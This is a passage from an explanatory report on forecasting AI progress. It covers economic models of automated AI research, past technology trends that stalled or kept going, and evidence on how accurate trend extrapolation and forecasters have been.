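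Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, an AI policy institute, models research as many tasks that all contribute to the result. If AI can do a share s of them, even an unlimited supply of AI workers can raise research output to at most

(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the human researchers would produce alone. The table covers the range of σ that he considers, with his central value in the middle.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
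|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 6× | 59× |
| 90% | 10× | 370× | 760,000× |

These are upper limits, and approaching them takes a great many AI workers. With a fixed number of chips, the number of workers can grow only if each one needs less compute. Tadepalli concludes that acceleration can sustain itself only if AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough and the compute needed for each task also falls quickly enough.

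He scores each requirement, and a score above 1 meets it. For running costs, he estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The score is the ratio of the logarithms of these two figures. At 1.07 it barely meets the requirement, and its 95% range is 0.45 to 2.52.

He estimates 3.45 for the spread of automation, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. He assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI and combines the growth of time horizons with the lengths of METR's test tasks. He calculates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The estimate would be too high if the remaining research tasks were hard because they require judgement rather than because they are long.

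Both requirements held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this isn't a probability, because his input ranges reflect only the spread of published estimates. Uncertainty about running costs affected the results most. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains produced an acceleration, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli's figures look more favourable to an acceleration than those of Cunningham and colleagues, partly because he asks whether the feedback would become self-sustaining as automation spreads, while they estimate how strong it is now. He also counts only the compute that runs AI workers, not the compute they would need for experiments and training.

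That omission could change the answer. Suppose research labour and experiments are initially equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 0.5. Even an unlimited number of AI researchers sharing today's chips for experiments could only double research output. If σ were above 1, there would be no such ceiling. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in 2025 from changes in wages and chip prices, but their results ranged from almost no substitution to easy substitution.

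An acceleration could also be brief. For example, if training software already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double the software's speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect short spurts of progress, because AI will improve some parts of the training process much faster than others. In a July 2026 report, the economist Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up and recombining work could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

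Faster progress in AI research might not carry over to other work. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate only on tasks with easily checked answers than to accelerate generally. In that case, AI could quickly get better at making training more efficient but improve slowly at the long, loosely defined projects that Todd doubted it could learn.

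## Which past technological exponentials stalled, and why?

Aircraft speed, railway building and processor clock speed all grew exponentially for decades and then stalled. Transistor counts and the prices of solar panels and batteries have kept improving. Heat stopped clock speeds from rising. In most of the other cases, the next step was physically possible, but too few people wanted to pay for it.

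The table compares eight cases. The yearly rates are compound averages between the first and last figures.

| Technology | Period of fast change | Change per year | Doublings or halvings | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft speed record | 60 km/h (1905) to 3,530 km/h (1976) | +6% | 5.9 | No increase |
| Intercontinental passenger speed | 35 km/h (1900) to 885 km/h (1958) | +6% | 4.7 | Up a few per cent, apart from Concorde |
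| Processor clock speed | 0.74 MHz (1971) to 3.8 GHz (2004) | +30% | 12.3 | Up 2–3% a year |
| US railway track | 37 km (1830) to about 400,000 km (1916) | +11% | 13.4 | Shrank |
| Transistors per chip | 2,300 (1971) to 50 billion (2021) | +40% | 24.4 | Still rising |
| Solar modules, price per watt | $100 (1976) to $0.40 (2019) | −12% | 8.0 | Lower since |
| Lithium-ion cells, price per kWh | $7,500 (1991) to $180 (2018) | −13% | 5.4 | Lower since |
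| Sequencing one human genome | $95 million (2001) to $500 (2022) | −44% | 17.5 | Much slower since 2015 |

The stalled technologies first doubled between about 5 and 13 times, so the cases suggest no typical number of doublings before a stall. Training compute for notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010 and had doubled about 30 times by 2025, more than anything in the table.

### Aircraft

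The Wright brothers' first flight, in 1903, reached 6.8 km/h. Aircraft passed 1,000 km/h in 1947, and in 1953 pilots broke the speed record four times, ending at 1,215 km/h, according to Kevin Kelly's essay *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* (The Technium). Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes this history as three or four generations of engine, each following an S-curve until it reached its limits and a better type replaced it, so that speeds kept rising overall.

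The rise in aircraft speed ended at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop the next generation, although physics allowed higher speeds. The X-15, an experimental American rocket plane, flew at over 7,200 km/h in 1967, but a bomber had to carry it aloft and it was used only for research.

Passenger travel stalled earlier and at a much lower speed. In IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* (2015), Vaclav Smil, who studies the history of energy and technology, points out that the Boeing 787 cruises only a few per cent faster than the Boeing 707 of 1958. Flying faster than sound takes much more fuel, and each further doubling of speed saves less time. A journey of 6,000 kilometres took about a week on an ocean liner and takes about seven hours on a jet. Doubling the jet's speed would save three and a half hours, and doubling it again would save less than two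 more.

Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but few travellers would pay the fares. The United States also reduced its market by banning civil supersonic flights over land in 1973 to prevent sonic booms.

### Speed curves that led to space and beyond

According to Kelly, in 1953 the US Air Force's research office plotted the speeds of the fastest air vehicles to help decide which aircraft to fund. The curve implied that a machine could reach orbital speed within four years and that flights to the Moon could follow fairly soon. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969.

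Simple exponential growth would have given a much later date than the Air Force's curve. Aircraft speed records rose about 6.5% a year between 1905 and 1953. Orbital speed is about 28,000 km/h, 23 times the 1953 record, and at that rate aircraft would have reached it around 2003. The Air Force must have drawn a curve with a rising growth rate, or included rockets. In 1944, German V-2 rockets had already flown several times faster than any aircraft.

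The story was also told after Sputnik, and a failed forecast would have been less likely to be retold. One early account came from G. Harry Stine, a former rocket engineer. *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, a reprint of part of his 1961 article, notes that he worked closely with a former chief of the Air Force's research office.

Stine took the method much further. He predicted that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", according to a 1997 mailing-list post by Damien Broderick, a writer on technology. Stine's energy curve implied that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces. *PREDICTION* (Sullivan, 1996) reports that, by his other curves, people born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents, and computers might have as many circuits as the human brain by 1970.

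An exponential curve never reaches infinity, but Stine's speed curve did because its growth rate kept rising. Suppose the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. All the doublings together then take

10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 years

and the curve becomes vertical in year 20. Broderick's criticism is that Stine had joined up four or five unrelated histories as if they were a single trend. Stine did not back down when Broderick asked him about the article in the 1990s.

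Extrapolating the top speed of human vehicles gives badly wrong results, even at a constant growth rate. That speed rose from about 100 km/h in 1900 to 30,000 km/h around 1960, or 10% a year. Nicoll (2024), in *Speculative Extrapolation*, calculates that another sixty years at that pace would have raised it to 9 million km/h, almost 1% of the speed of light, whereas astronauts returning from the Moon travel at about 40,000 km/h.

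### Clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it can take per second. Intel had expected processors to reach 10 GHz, but progress nearly stopped after the Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in 2004. Supply voltages were no longer falling, so a faster clock produced more heat than ordinary cooling could remove. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors ran at about 6 GHz.

Processor performance did stall for programs that have to run their steps in sequence. Smil (2023), in *Tech Progress Is Slowing Down*, reports that the performance of the best processors grew 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% a year from 2003 to 2011, and less than 4% a year from 2015 to 2018. Processors became about five times as fast in the eight years after 2003, when the earlier pace would have made them 28 times as fast.

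Transistor counts kept growing, though somewhat more slowly. Smil's figures show one doubling every 2.75 years, from 1.9 billion transistors in a 2008 Intel Xeon to 23.6 billion in a chip from a decade later. The trend looks steadier over a longer period. *Explosive Power Beats Even Moore's Law* (Smil, 2022) gives counts of 2,300 in 1971 and over 50 billion half a century later, or one doubling every two years.

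Chipmakers use the extra transistors to do more calculations in parallel, which suits AI unusually well because a neural network consists largely of multiplications that can be done at the same time. The performance per dollar of AI chips has therefore kept doubling about every two and a half years, although each circuit runs little faster than it did in 2004. Denning and Lewis (2017) argue more generally in *Exponential Laws of Computing Growth* that computing grows at several levels, from chips to whole systems to the communities that adopt them, and that companies sustain the growth by switching technology when the current one stops being worthwhile.

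A forecast based on clock speed alone would have wrongly predicted a stall in computing power, though it would have been about right for the speed of ordinary single-threaded software.

### When buyers wanted something else

Kelly also cites American railways, writing that the country had 37 kilometres of track in 1830 and that the length doubled every decade for 60 years. The two figures can't both be right, because six doublings of 37 kilometres give only about 2,400, and the network grew much faster than that. It peaked at about 400,000 kilometres in 1916. Then cars, lorries and aircraft took over much of the traffic. People continued to travel more, but railway companies had little reason to lay new track.

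Digital cameras changed in the same way, but faster. For about a decade, manufacturers fitted exponentially more pixels onto each sensor, until buyers had enough resolution and began to care about speed and pictures in poor light.

Silicon wafers also stopped growing, at a diameter of 300 millimetres. In 1975 Gordon Moore had extrapolated their diameter to nearly two metres by 2000 to show how ridiculous such exercises could be. Chips kept improving, so wafer size was another component of progress that stalled without stopping the wider trend.

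Growth can also change pace without hitting any limit. Larry Roberts, the main designer of the internet's predecessor, found that the cost of sending data halved every 79 months until about 1993. After deregulation and the spread of optical fibre, it halved every 12 months. IBM increased the density of its hard disks by about 25% a year from 1956 to 1991, which kept it comfortably profitable. Smaller rivals improved faster, so IBM raised its target to 60% a year, and by the late 1990s the industry was improving density by more than 100% a year. The pace of improvement may therefore depend partly on how much competition a technology's makers face, as well as on the technology itself.

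### Technologies that kept improving

Around 2009, Kelly cited solar panels and batteries as technologies that were improving steadily but not exponentially. Solar modules then became over 80% cheaper within about ten years. His mistake is the opposite of Stine's, and it shows how hard it is to recognise an exponential during a slow stretch.

Falling prices helped pay for further progress in both technologies. Cheaper solar panels attracted new buyers, manufacturers made more of them, and the increased production lowered costs again. *I, Exponential*, from the investor's newsletter Not Boring, emphasises how much this depends on people continually finding new methods, suppliers and customers. From the 1990s, the chip industry's American trade association coordinated this work by publishing a roadmap showing suppliers which improvements the industry needed and when, so each company could invest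 on the assumption that the others would keep up.

DNA sequencing improved fastest, but at a very uneven pace. The cost of sequencing a human genome halved about every 20 months between 2001 and late 2007, reaching about $7 million. Machines that read many fragments in parallel then spread quickly, and the cost halved about every eight months until 2015, reaching roughly $1,200. It took nearly seven more years to fall to about $500. Cost forecasts that extrapolated the recent trend would have been far too high if made in 2007 and far too low if made in 2015.

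Kelly noticed that nearly all the lasting exponentials he could find came from making things smaller. A smaller transistor uses less energy and costs less. By contrast, the power an aircraft needs to overcome air resistance rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so doubling the speed takes about eight times the power.

Computing power for AI has grown both through better chips, which improve partly by shrinking, and through higher spending on larger data centres that use more electricity. Higher spending accounts for about two thirds of the recent growth. That part of the trend resembles the growth of railways and aircraft more than that of transistors, and it could likewise stall if the next step is not worth its price.

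### The critics' general case

Smil argues that Moore's law has given people unrealistic expectations of technology as a whole. He calculates how fast some other important technologies improved:

- American corn yields rose 2% a year after 1950.
- The efficiency of indoor lighting rose 2.6% a year between 1881 and 2014.
- The fuel efficiency of new American cars rose 2.5% a year between 1973 and 2014.
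- The energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2010.

Most of the rates Smil finds lie between 1.5% and 3%. At 2% a year, doubling takes 35 years. These rates are good evidence against expecting every industry to progress like chipmaking, but weaker evidence about AI, which runs on chips. Faster, Please!'s *What's so funny 'bout peace, love, and exponential economic growth?* notes that Smil's charge of hype leaves out information technology. But in his 2023 essay, Smil predicts that rapid exponential growth in computing will soon end too, mainly because transistors are nearing the size of atoms. The industry's roadmaps show that chipmakers have other, slower ways to improve chips.

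Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster listed among the critics of the Singularity in doc.surf's *technological singularity*, treats growth in a limited environment as logistic. In his view, an apparent exponential is only the first half of an S-curve. His principle does not specify the level at which growth stops.

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves argued that software as capable as a person would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought, which would come slowly because of a "complexity brake". The further scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more often they have to extend their theories. Breakthroughs also come irregularly, so faster computers would not bring them on schedule.

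AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks the argument into steps and lists copying a brain and building something equivalent from scratch as two other routes to the software. AI developers have since taken the second route, training language models on text without first working out how human thought works. The brake Allen and Greaves described therefore did not hold back progress over the following fifteen years, though it could still apply to the search for better training methods.

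*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum essay by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, lists five limits: computing power, algorithms, data, the pace of science, and how far anyone can predict the world. The author illustrates the limit on algorithms with methods for sorting lists, which improved greatly between 1956 and 1959 but only slightly since. The pace of science is a limit, the author argues, because an AI could produce hypotheses quickly but would have to test them in slow physical experiments. The author argues that any one of the five limits would be enough to end exponential growth, and expects AI to level off at about the ability of a very intelligent person who remembers all human knowledge.

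The essay argues against the idea of an AI that rapidly improves itself without limit, not against a few more years of growth. It makes a reasonable case that growth must slow, but a much weaker one that it will slow near human ability. A commenter pointed out that people learn from far less data than AI models do, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible. Human intelligence is also limited by neurons that fire at most about 100 times a second and by a head that has to fit through the birth canal, so there is no obvious reason to think it is close to a maximum. The author conceded that the argument about algorithms was the weakest of the five.

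### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil expects each technology to level off, as his critic, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, grants in *The Singularity Is Far*. But Kurzweil argues that the pressure to find a successor grows as a technology nears its limits. For example, engineers moved to transistors when they couldn't shrink vacuum tubes any further.

He also answers the objection that transport stalled, arguing that phones and computer networks now meet many of the needs that people once travelled for, so there is little demand for faster travel. But Kelly notes that people have kept travelling further every year. A better explanation is that the next increase in speed would have cost a great deal and saved little time.

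In his 2011 reply to Allen and Greaves, Kurzweil complained that they had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his book. That may be fair, but it doesn't show that successor technologies arrive on time. Aircraft engineers switched engine types several times and then stopped, so past switches don't guarantee another one. Another switch requires both a new technology and someone willing to pay for it.

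AI companies currently meet the second condition easily, with capital spending approaching $1 trillion a year. The first condition is less certain, because chipmakers don't expect stacked transistors until about 2033 or channels made of two-dimensional materials until the early 2040s. Both would arrive too late to support a forecast about 2030.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

The economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the doubling of computer chip density described by Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

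In the 2017 version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated the effective number of researchers for each year from 1971 to 2014 by dividing the total research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the wages of highly educated workers. They then calculated research productivity by dividing the growth rate of chip density by that number. Density grew at a steady 35% a year, compounded continuously, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year.

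The size of the fall depends on which research is counted. Counting only work closely related to chips gives an eightfold fall, and a broader measure gives a 26-fold one. Counting only Intel's research gives a 347-fold fall, mainly because Intel was tiny in 1971. Nintil reports that a follow-up study found the same pattern outside the United States.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that the apparent fall in research productivity is less surprising than it sounds. After 25 doublings, chips are more than 30 million times as dense, so each new doubling adds tens of millions of times as many transistors as the first did. It seems odd to call researchers less productive when 18 or 25 times as many of them achieve that. Bloom and colleagues measure the effort behind each percentage gain. This is the right measure for asking whether exponential growth can continue, but it is misleading for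 judging how much researchers accomplish.

Critics can reasonably conclude that exponential progress does not sustain itself. The chip industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep doubling density every two, and no industry can do that forever. But supporters can point out that the industry managed it for more than four decades, because better chips earned enough to pay for the research. Density grew about 35% a year and research effort 6.8%, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of density. The return on research was far lower in American agriculture, where research on corn seed grew 7.8% a year and yields of the main crops only about 1.5%, so each doubling of effort came with about a fifth of a doubling in yield.

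The same figures show what would happen if research effort stopped growing. Suppose the growth rate of density is proportional to the number of researchers, S, and falls as density, A, rises:

growth rate = constant × S × A^(−β)

For growth to stay at 35% while S rises 6.8% a year, β must be 6.8 ÷ 35, or about 0.19. If S then stays fixed, the growth rate after t years is

35% ÷ (1 + 0.068 × t)

Progress would slow gradually. The doubling time would lengthen from 2 years to 3.3 years after a decade and 4.7 years after two decades, and the growth rate would halve in about 15 years.

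AI research would slow much sooner, because its effort has been growing much faster. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort and the efficiency of training methods have both roughly tripled each year. That is a continuous rate of about 110% a year for each, and because the two rates are equal, β is 1. If effort stopped growing, the growth rate of efficiency would halve in about 11 months. The estimate is rough, and AI systems that do useful research would add to the effort even if companies stopped hiring. But it suggests that AI progress depends more on continued growth in its inputs than Moore's law did.

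## How accurate has it been to extrapolate technology trends?

Extrapolating the cost of a technology has usually worked well for a few years ahead, but forecasts for a decade or more can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. The best evidence comes from studies that test one simple rule on dozens of technologies. Nearly all of these studies track what a product costs, whereas AI forecasts mostly extrapolate how much computing power companies buy. Forecasters have also repeatedly predicted the end of trends that then continued.

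### Testing the method on 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) hindcast the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and beer. For each past year in a technology's record, they forecast later costs using only earlier data, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

They treated cost as a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, then

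y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock whose typical size (standard deviation) is K. Solar modules had μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15, so their cost fell about 10% in an average year, but single years often differed from that by 15 percentage points. Each shock permanently moves the starting point for later years, so errors accumulate.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond extend the average of the last m yearly changes. The expected squared error, in logarithms, is

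K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term in the brackets comes from future shocks, which nobody could predict even if they knew the trend exactly. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, and it grows with the square of τ because a forecaster who gets the yearly rate wrong repeats the error every year. The fraction in front allows for uncertainty about K.

The second problem is much worse when the record is short. The expected squared error of a ten-year forecast is 60K² if the record contains five yearly changes, 26K² if it contains ten and 14K² if it contains 33.

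The actual errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but their squares were about twice the predicted size. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so shocks cancel out less often than they would if they were independent. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this.

Suppose a product costs $100 today, has ten yearly cost changes on record, and has the same drift and volatility as solar modules.

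| | 3 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | $74 | $37 |
| 90% range, independent shocks | $43–128 | $11–126 |
| 90% range, with the correction | $37–147 | $7–189 |

The corrected ranges are approximate because the correction is less accurate for short records. After ten years, the product could plausibly cost anywhere from a fourteenth of today's price to almost double today's price. With 33 yearly changes on record instead of ten, the corrected ten-year range narrows to $11–126.

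Farmer and Lafond's trend for solar modules can now be checked against later prices. Starting from $0.82 per watt in 2013, it implies about $0.30 in 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the typical 2023 price at $0.26. The forecast was good, although the gap is slightly larger after adjusting for inflation, because the forecast is in 2013 dollars and the later price is in 2020 dollars.

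At the longest forecast horizons, technologies tended to improve a little more slowly than the trend implied, which favours the sceptics. But the difference was not statistically significant for forecasts of up to 11 years, and few records were long enough to test longer forecasts.

### Does progress depend on time or on production?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas on 62 technologies. Two did best:

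- Moore's law, in its general form, says that cost falls by the same percentage every year: cost ∝ e^(−at).
- Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, says that cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles: cost ∝ X^(−w), where X is everything produced so far.

Wright's law was slightly more accurate. In almost every case, production had also grown roughly exponentially, and when it does, the two laws make the same forecast. If cumulative production grows at a rate g, then w = a/g. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, by a similar amount.

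The two laws make different predictions when production's growth rate changes. Suppose cost has fallen 12% a year while cumulative production grew 30% a year, so w is 0.4. If that growth then slows to 10%, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall only 4% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 12%.

This could matter for AI because, if spending on chips levelled off, cumulative production would grow more slowly, and under Wright's law so would performance per dollar. The existing data can't show which law to trust in that situation, because production rarely fell sharply for the technologies Nagy and colleagues studied.

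Nagy and colleagues also show that forecasts quickly lose useful precision as they extend further into the future. They used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, so the top of the range is more than 27 times the bottom.

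### Newer tests

The largest recent test examined how widely technologies are used rather than what they cost. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, collected the histories of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. They fitted a lopsided S-curve to the early part of each history and used it to forecast the rest. The central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual values, even decades ahead and when the technology had reached only 5% of its eventual level.

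That impressive result comes from technologies that completed their S-curves. A forecaster in the middle of a trend doesn't know whether the technology is at 5% or 50% of its eventual level. Forecasts for technologies that are still growing are much less certain. For example, the 90% range for world solar output in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 trillion kilowatt-hours a year.

Baumgärtner and Farmer instead divided costs into parts. For solar power, both the modules and everything else, such as installation and permits, became about 12% cheaper each year. For wind power, turbines became about 4% cheaper each year, but average spending on everything else had not fallen in almost three decades. Wind power should therefore approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour and cost $43 in 2050, while solar power falls to about $8.

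Someone who extrapolated only the total cost of wind power would have missed the cost floor, because it shows in the total only once turbines are a small part of that total.

### What the samples leave out

The studies that track cost provide little evidence about technologies that failed. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record. A forecaster at the start of that record could not have known which ones to drop. Nuclear electricity, for example, became more expensive. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and production, which probably favours products that succeeded.

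The sample is also a poor match for AI. Chemicals and metals account for 43 of the 66 technologies, and much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 book. A forecast of AI capability has to predict whether a product can do something new, which a lower price for polystyrene doesn't show. *Technological knowledge progress* applied the same laws to whole economies, using data on 66 developing and emerging countries from 1995 to 2017, and found mixed results.

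No technology in the sample improved as fast as AI training compute has grown. Training compute has grown 4.1-fold a year, a logarithmic rate of 1.41, while the fastest technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, improved at a rate of 0.84. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster were also less predictable, with K equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement.

Applying their method to AI compute therefore means extrapolating beyond their data, but it shows how much depends on volatility. With fifteen yearly changes since 2010 and a forecast four years ahead, the 90% range would be:

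- a factor of about 3.4 either way if AI compute were as steady as transistor prices (K = 0.24), which is equivalent to being about ten months early or late
- a factor of more than 250 either way if its volatility followed the fitted line (K ≈ 1.09), so that the low end of the range would mean almost no growth in four years

None of these hindcasts covers AI capability. INET Oxford, the institute where Farmer and Lafond work, has started a programme to forecast how AI spreads and improves.

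### Trends that outlasted their predicted end

Forecasts of solar power are the best-known case of predicting that growth would slow sooner than it did. In 2009 the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. The forecast implied growth of about 12% a year, but actual growth was about 40%.

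According to Astral Codex Ten, the agency then kept predicting in its yearly outlook that new installations would level off, but they kept growing. The United Nations made a similar mistake by repeatedly forecasting that declines in countries' birth rates were about to slow.

Statistical methods can produce the same bias. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) finds that standard ways of fitting an S-curve tend to underestimate its ceiling, and can do so even when 30% of the curve is visible.

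But extending the growth trend of solar power would also have produced a wrong forecast. Farmer and Lafond calculated in 2015 that, on the existing trend, solar could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. In an ambitious IEA scenario, it would supply 16% of electricity in 2050. Solar reached about 7% of world electricity in 2024, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. The IEA scenario therefore looks too low, and the extrapolation was far too high.

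Farmer and Lafond warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. AI compute is a quantity that companies buy and install, so its growth may be less reliable than Farmer and Lafond's results for cost suggest.

People have also predicted the end of Moore's law for decades. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had declared it finished by 2021, and *The pace of progress 4 years later* reports that he still says so. Yet the number of transistors in Nvidia's leading product almost quadrupled between 2020 and 2024, which is about one doubling every two years.

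Huang's claim is easier to defend if Moore's law means that each transistor gets cheaper. Nvidia achieved about half of that increase by putting two pieces of silicon in one package, and buyers have to pay for both. TechInsights' *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* makes the same distinction, arguing that the use of smaller transistors to reduce costs has ended. Whether these predictions failed depends on which trend the forecaster meant, and a forecast about AI likewise needs to specify what is supposed to stop.

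### How well have individual forecasters done?

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a review of the many predictions made by three science-fiction writers. He had commissioned researchers to collect and score the predictions.

| Forecaster | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, leaving out ambiguous ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
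| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |

Karnofsky considered this a respectable record for predictions made decades ahead. A good score is hard to define, though, because getting half the predictions right should be easy if they were safe but would be remarkable if they were surprising.

The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher conclusion the same year. He took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing them himself, and found that all of them had poor records. He scored Kurzweil at 7%, whereas Kurzweil had scored himself at 86%, counting 127 of 147 predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct. The two lists of predictions differ, but much of the gap comes from how strictly each man judged vague wording.

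The more accurate forecasters in Luu's review tended to know their subject in detail. But he found them from memory, so he may have remembered them because they had been right.

These audits are weak evidence about extrapolation, because most of the predictions are about particular products or social changes, not the future value of a measured quantity. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* is weak evidence for the same reason. It judged *MIT Technology Review*'s forecasts of breakthrough technologies to be poor, and suggested that the magazine might have done better by watching for components that were already improving quickly, such as integrated circuits and lasers.

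Short-range forecasts of AI have been closer. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecaster expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The best score rose from 72% at the start to 81% at the end. Some forecasters had argued that scores usually rise quickly on the steep part of an S-curve. Forecasters made a larger error on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, where they underestimated progress.

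### Sudden jumps

Technology can also improve faster than past trends predict. In 2020, AI Impacts reported the results of a search for sudden jumps in 37 technology trends. It measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress. For ten events, that figure was clearly more than 100 years on at least one measure. Nuclear weapons, for example, abruptly increased the explosive energy available per kilogram.

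The researchers looked at many of these trends because someone thought they contained a jump, so jumps are probably less common than this sample suggests. Still, a smooth past record does not rule out a break in either direction. The random-walk model only partly allows for such breaks, because its error ranges reflect the breaks in the 53 cost records, and none of those was as abrupt as the first atomic bomb.

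### Which past trends should AI be compared with?

A base rate depends on the set of cases a forecaster chooses, and people can reasonably disagree about which set AI compute belongs to. Farmer and Lafond's data show how much this choice matters. The table counts the technologies whose costs fell by a statistically significant amount.

| Class | Costs clearly fell |
|---|---|
| Electronic hardware | 4 of 4 |
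| Genomics | 1 of 1 |
| Chemicals and metals | 39 of 43 |
| Consumer goods | 3 of 4 |
| Food | 2 of 4 |
| Energy | 4 of 10 |
| All technologies | 53 of 66 |

Someone who compares AI with electronics will be much more confident of continued improvement than someone who compares it with energy because data centres need so much electricity. Most of the technology classes are too small to support a precise rate.

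Spending trends differ from chip trends because spending can't outgrow the economy. If AI capital spending kept growing about 70% a year, it would exceed present world output in under nine years. Unless AI makes the economy much larger, this growth has almost no chance of lasting another decade, however reliable chip trends have been.

The choice of class changes a four-year forecast by more than a factor of ten. For the last two cases in the next table, performance per dollar is assumed to keep doubling every two and a half years.

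| How AI compute behaves | Yearly purchases of computing power after four years |
|---|---|
| Like a chip trend, with the recent 2.5-fold growth continuing | 39 times today's |
| Like a spending boom that levels off now | 3 times |
| Like a spending boom that ends with spending cut in half | 1.5 times |

The widest reference class, all exponential trends, is the least useful. Every exponential trend eventually ends, but that 100% base rate can't be used to predict when.

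Baumgärtner and Farmer's treatment of wind power suggests forecasting each part of a trend from its own history, so the whole trend need not be assigned to a single class. For AI, the record of electronic hardware is a reasonable guide to performance per dollar, which accounts for about a third of recent growth. The rest depends mainly on spending, about which the hindcasts provide hardly any evidence.

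### Does a trend need an explanation?

Some critics reject extrapolation altogether. The physicist David Deutsch has argued that predicting a trend will continue, without a good explanation of what causes it, is no better than appealing to magic. Extrapolation can produce absurd results. For example, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about 300-fold over roughly the three years to early 2026. Six more years at that rate would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the world's present annual output.

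Forecasters can reject that result because the size of the world economy is a known limit. The objection is stronger when a limit exists but nobody has noticed it. In *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, Tankwa (2026) argues that S-curves are best treated as patterns in data, not as causes or universal laws. He says that using them carelessly can make a messy and politically contested process look inevitable.

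Defenders of extrapolation reply that forecasts based on causal explanations have often done worse. Farmer and Lafond report that American experts on nuclear power underestimated its cost by about a factor of three for several decades. They also note that experts may share the same information, copy one another or have an interest in the outcome. Critics who list the known obstacles to a trend also can't account for solutions that engineers have yet to invent.

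Extra detail can also make a statistical model's forecasts worse. Nagy and colleagues tested a formula that combined the effects of time and production. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they left it out of their final comparison.

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar result from comparing two models that predicted whether a technical capability would advance in a given year. The first used four measures of the capability's past advances, and the second added twenty measures of the products on the market. The second model's rankings were less accurate in most of the 19 test years, from 2005 to 2023. It was also overconfident when it gave an advance a high probability.

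These results support simple trends over complicated models fitted to limited data, but they don't show that causes are irrelevant. Splitting wind power into turbines and everything else takes only a little causal knowledge but completely changes the long-term forecast. A forecaster of AI compute can similarly extend the chip trend and then ask who would pay for each further increase in spending.

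## Can the data show when AI's own curve will bend?

The data can't yet show when growth in AI's abilities will slow, because an S-curve stays close to an exponential until it is about halfway to its ceiling. Measurements up to November 2026 show no clear slowdown. In February 2026, three researchers fitted an S-curve to the best-known series and concluded that growth had already passed its fastest point. Newer models have gone well beyond the ceiling that curve implies.

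### Two curves through the same readings

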